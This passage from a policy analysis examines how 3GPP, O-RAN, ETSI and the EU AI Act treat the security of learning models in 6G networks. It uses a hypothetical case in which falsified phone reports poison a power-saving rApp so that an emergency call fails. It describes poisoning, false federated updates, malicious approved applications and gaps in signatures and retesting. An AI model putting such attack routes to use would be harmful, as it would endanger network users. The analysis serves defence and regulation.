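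Version 0.3.0 of 3GPP's *Study on Security for the 6G System* (February 2026) therefore has seven security areas, none of them on AI. SA3 can still add one while the study is open. Ericsson's *Designing 6G security* predicts that SA3 will write security standards for AI systems, and argues that security has to be part of these systems from the start because the first 6G release will set the foundation for years. Orange's objection is reasonable too, since nobody can protect an interface that does not exist yet. But phones will supply training data under every architecture that 3GPP is considering, so SA3 could study poisoned measurements before 3GPP chooses one.

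Two parts of the 6G study that SA3 did approve are relevant to the failed call. One covers collecting data for security monitoring from the core network, the management systems and whatever the network receives from phones. This might help an operator notice a group of phones sending odd reports. But it rules out new messages from phones for this purpose, so a phone would not have to supply extra evidence that its reports are true.

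The other concerns short control messages, including phones' reports of how much data they have waiting. Stronger protection could stop an outsider from altering these reports, but it would not stop the hijacked phones in the example, which send false reports under their own valid identities. InterDigital submitted a paper on malicious and compromised phones in November, but the meeting did not get to it.

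SA3 has not settled how to describe an attacker. In February, ten companies wanted to remove the study's annex on attackers, and nine organisations wanted to keep it. They postponed the decision until Ericsson had supplied an example. Without such a description, it is hard to say whether 6G security must withstand threats such as a hijacked phone or an approved but malicious application.

SA3's other recent work on AI has a similar limit. It can show that data came from a particular phone and that nobody changed them in transit, but not that the phone measured them correctly. 3GPP's *Presentation of Report to TSG* (2026) summarises a study of how phones send data to train models that run on phones. The study covers users' consent, the identity and permissions of both ends of the connection, and protection of the data in transit. 3GPP's *Presentation of TR 33.786 to SA plenary* (2026) describes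 a study of who may use certain AI services. SA3 could not agree on how to answer a question about users' consent for models that the network trains on phones' data.

### Should a standard cover the security of algorithms?

3GPP's position that algorithms are outside its scope appears in several texts, and they do not all have the same standing.

| Text | Position | Status |
|---|---|---|
| *38.300*, for 5G | Algorithms and models are out of scope | Approved specification |
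| 5G poisoning study, November 2022 draft | Countermeasures are left to the implementation | Draft of a study that 3GPP later approved |
| Huawei, HiSilicon and Lenovo's text for 6G, 2025 | The design and security of algorithms are out of scope | Proposed only |
| Merged text for 6G, February 2026 | SA3 should study the AI mechanisms in the 6G architecture | Noted, not approved |

3GPP has approved the exclusion of algorithms and models for 5G radio networks. The broader wording, which also excludes the security of algorithms, was only a proposal for 6G, and its sponsors later backed a text without that wording.

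There is a good case for leaving algorithms to vendors. Standards exist mainly so that equipment from different companies can work together, and two base stations can exchange load forecasts without using the same model. Vendors also compete on the quality of their models. A standard could also require a poor defence. If 3GPP had made the median compulsory for federated learning, operators might have had to use it for years, despite its failures in Shome and Eiers's tests.

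But 3GPP can set requirements for a model's results without specifying the model. It already does this with the scores that phones report for channel prediction. SA3 also writes security tests for network products, and in November 2025 it agreed to prepare them for the gateway that controls outside applications' access to network functions.

A test for the power-saving rApp could work the same way. The tester would feed it a month of recorded measurements, with 1 percent of the phones' reports falsified, and check how far the threshold moved. A limit of one block, for example, would apply equally to a neural network and to a simple average. Vendors might tune their models to a published test, so the tester would need to vary the false reports. Such a test would still be much better than "N/A", and it would not reveal how the model works. The arguments for excluding algorithm design are convincing,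 but they therefore do not justify excluding algorithm security.

### A valid signature on a changed model

The O-RAN Alliance's threat analysis includes poisoned training data and altered models. The Alliance's main controls for applications are signed packages, certificates and permissions, which apply when the operator installs each application.

The effect of these controls depends on how the rApp is updated. If the vendor trains a new version and ships it as a new package, the operator's platform checks a new signature. If the rApp changes its own threshold overnight, there is no new package, and the old signature stays valid because it covers the software the vendor delivered, not what it has learned since. Attestation of the running code would have the same gap, and O-RAN has not yet specified an attestation method.

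ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025) deals with updates more directly, treating upgrades as a separate stage in a model's life with its own risks to integrity and availability. It also covers poisoning, evasion and backdoors. However, it is a technical report that describes problems rather than setting out duties.

ETSI's baseline security standard for AI, EN 304 223, requires developers to treat a major update as a new version of the model and repeat the security tests. They must also publish cryptographic hashes, or digital fingerprints, of model components they supply to others, so that customers can detect changed files. The company that runs the system must keep logs and should check them for signs of drift or poisoning.

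This is the closest any of these standards comes to requiring a test of the imagined update, but whether it applies depends on what counts as "major". A change from 30 to 35 blocks is small, and the vendor may not know about it. If the threshold rose by one block on each of five nights, no single step would look major. The standard is also voluntary unless a law or a contract makes it binding, so the operator would have to include it in the purchase contract. The contract would also have to define a major update, for example as any total change of more than three blocks since the last test.

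The Global Coalition on Telecommunications, a group of seven governments, published security principles for 6G in March 2026. They are also voluntary, so a regulator could not use them to make the vendor or operator test the update.

### When a network component is high-risk

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its strictest duties apply only to high-risk systems. These include AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, which includes public mobile networks. A safety component either performs a safety function or endangers people or property when it fails.

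The Act's introductory text limits such components to systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people's health and safety, but that the infrastructure can function without. It gives the example of a fire alarm control system in a cloud computing centre, and it excludes components used only for cybersecurity. Regulators and courts have yet to apply this definition to a network that learns, so the table gives a probable reading.

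| Component | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion detector | Probably not | Its only purpose is cybersecurity |
| Forecaster for planning new capacity | Probably not | A bad forecast does not directly endanger anyone |
| Power-saving rApp | Disputable | Its purpose is to save energy, but a failure can block emergency calls |
| Model that protects emergency calls during an overload | Probably | Its purpose is to protect people |

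A poisoned intrusion detector could leave a whole network open to attack, yet the duties on poisoning described below probably wouldn't apply to it. The vendor of the power-saving rApp also has an incentive to describe it purely as an energy product, because the classification depends on the intended purpose. Even a system in a listed category can be exempt from the strict duties if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider makes this assessment itself and must document it.

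A model inside a phone or base station can also become high-risk as a safety component of radio equipment, but only if EU law requires an outside body to assess that equipment.

The duties for safety components of critical infrastructure were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028. Both dates come before the expected launch of 6G. A system already on the market when its duties start to apply comes under them only if its design later changes significantly, so an rApp that an operator installed on a 5G network in 2027 and later carried over to 6G might stay outside them. Nightly changes to a threshold would probably not count as a change of design.

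### What Article 15 requires of a system that learns

If a regulator treats the power-saving rApp as high-risk, Article 15 of the Act requires it to be accurate, robust and secure throughout its life. For systems that continue to learn, developers must also eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which the Act calls a feedback loop.

The rule is relevant to networks because a switched-off cell takes no measurements, and a traffic classifier that labels its own training data trains on its own errors. Under the Act, a provider would have to show how it limits such effects but could choose the method, for example leaving some cells on at random to collect unbiased measurements.

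Article 15 also requires the provider, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including manipulated training data, manipulated pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The false reports in the example are clearly attacks of this kind.

The Act covers two other attacks less clearly. False updates in federated learning need not involve any training data, and the Act uses the term "model poisoning" for tampering with pre-trained components. Its list of attacks is probably not exhaustive, so a regulator could still include false updates. The same article refers to attacks by "unauthorised third parties". A malicious xApp that the operator has approved and given write access is authorised in the technical sense, so its developer could argue that the phrase does not apply. A sensible reading would treat misuse of a permission as unauthorised,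 but the text is ambiguous.

### Planned changes and substantial modifications

A provider must carry out a conformity assessment before selling a high-risk system, to check that it meets the Act's requirements. For critical infrastructure, the provider does this itself, without an outside body. The system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

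The EU AI Act does not treat a change to a learning system as a substantial modification if the provider determined the change in advance and described it in the technical documentation, along with the means of keeping the system compliant. Without this exception, every nightly update could count as a substantial modification, and systems that learn would be impractical to sell.

The vendor of the rApp might describe the following plan. The threshold may change once a night, stay between 20 and 40 blocks, and learn only from the operator's own cells. The rApp must also pass a fixed set of recorded cases after each change. Different updates would then have different legal effects:

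| Update | Probable result |
|---|---|
| The threshold goes from 30 to 35 and the tests pass | Planned change, no new assessment |
| The threshold goes to 45 | Outside the plan, and a substantial modification if it affects compliance |
| The rApp starts to decide which phones lose service first | Substantial modification, because the purpose has changed |

The poisoned update in the example belongs in the first row because its size is within the plan, and a set of old recorded cases may not include the evening when the cell was needed. The exception therefore saves the provider from repeating the whole assessment but does not make an update trustworthy. The provider must still meet Article 15, so it could be in breach if it had no reasonable protection against false reports, even though every update stayed within the plan.

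A narrow range would limit the harm. If the vendor had allowed only 28 to 32 blocks, the false reports could have moved the threshold by no more than two blocks. But a narrow range also limits what the rApp can usefully learn, and a provider that wants to avoid new assessments has a reason to set the widest range it can defend.

The plan also affects who is responsible. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. Suppose the operator connects the rApp to data from a second network, which the vendor's plan does not allow, and the rApp no longer meets the requirements. The operator would then be responsible as provider for a model whose inner workings it may never have seen.

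### Who answers for the failed call

A high-risk system must log events automatically, and the provider and the operator must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. The operator must monitor the system and tell the provider about serious incidents, which the provider reports to the authorities. A death caused by the failed emergency call would be a serious incident, and the provider would have to report it within ten days. The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

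One overloaded cell would hardly count as a disruption of that kind. The duty to report would therefore depend on whether someone was badly hurt and whether anyone connected the injury with the model. The log might show that the cell switched off at 18:05 because demand was below 35 blocks. To learn why the threshold was 35, an investigator would need the previous version of the model and the measurements from the day of the update. The Act requires logs that help trace how the system worked, but it does not explicitly require a copy of every version or of the data behind it. 3GPP's messages between base stations do not help either, because in *38.300* they do not indicate what the receiver will use the data for. The company that trains the model has to keep its own record of which measurements it used.

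Compensation falls under a separate law, the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person can claim against the manufacturer of a defective product without proving negligence, and a court deciding whether the product was defective must consider its ability to keep learning. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect arose after the sale, but not if the cause was software, including an update, that was still under its control.

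In the imagined case, the vendor would blame the operator's data, and the operator would blame the model for accepting false reports. The outcome could depend on who could change or stop the nightly learning. If the vendor could do so remotely, it would struggle to claim that the rApp was outside its control.

### Duties that nobody has

If the rApp is not high-risk, none of these texts requires anyone to retest it after it makes a small update to itself. Even if it is high-risk, the provider decides in its plan which tests to run after an update and how often.

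Nobody has a clear duty to check that phones' reports are true. The phone maker does not control a hijacked phone, 3GPP's studies concentrate on identity and transmission, and the vendor may receive only totals for each cell. The operator is best placed to check, because it can compare a phone's reports with the traffic the phone sends.

The Act also leaves a gap when several models interact, because each system is assessed separately. If the power-saving rApp and another vendor's load balancer both stay within their plans but together overload the cell near the clinic, each vendor can show that its own product behaved as documented. Only the operator sees both, and the Act gives it no specific duty to test them together. Federated learning has a similar problem when several operators train one model, because a poisoned contribution can come from a company that is neither the provider nor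 the user of the system that fails.

Someone must be able to stop the learning at any hour. For a high-risk system, the operator must assign competent people to oversee it, and they must be able to interrupt it. But switching off the rApp does not restore last week's threshold, and the Act does not specify who must keep a safe earlier version ready. An operator can settle this in the purchase contract by requiring the vendor to supply a rollback that works without the vendor's help and by naming the person on its own staff who may use it.
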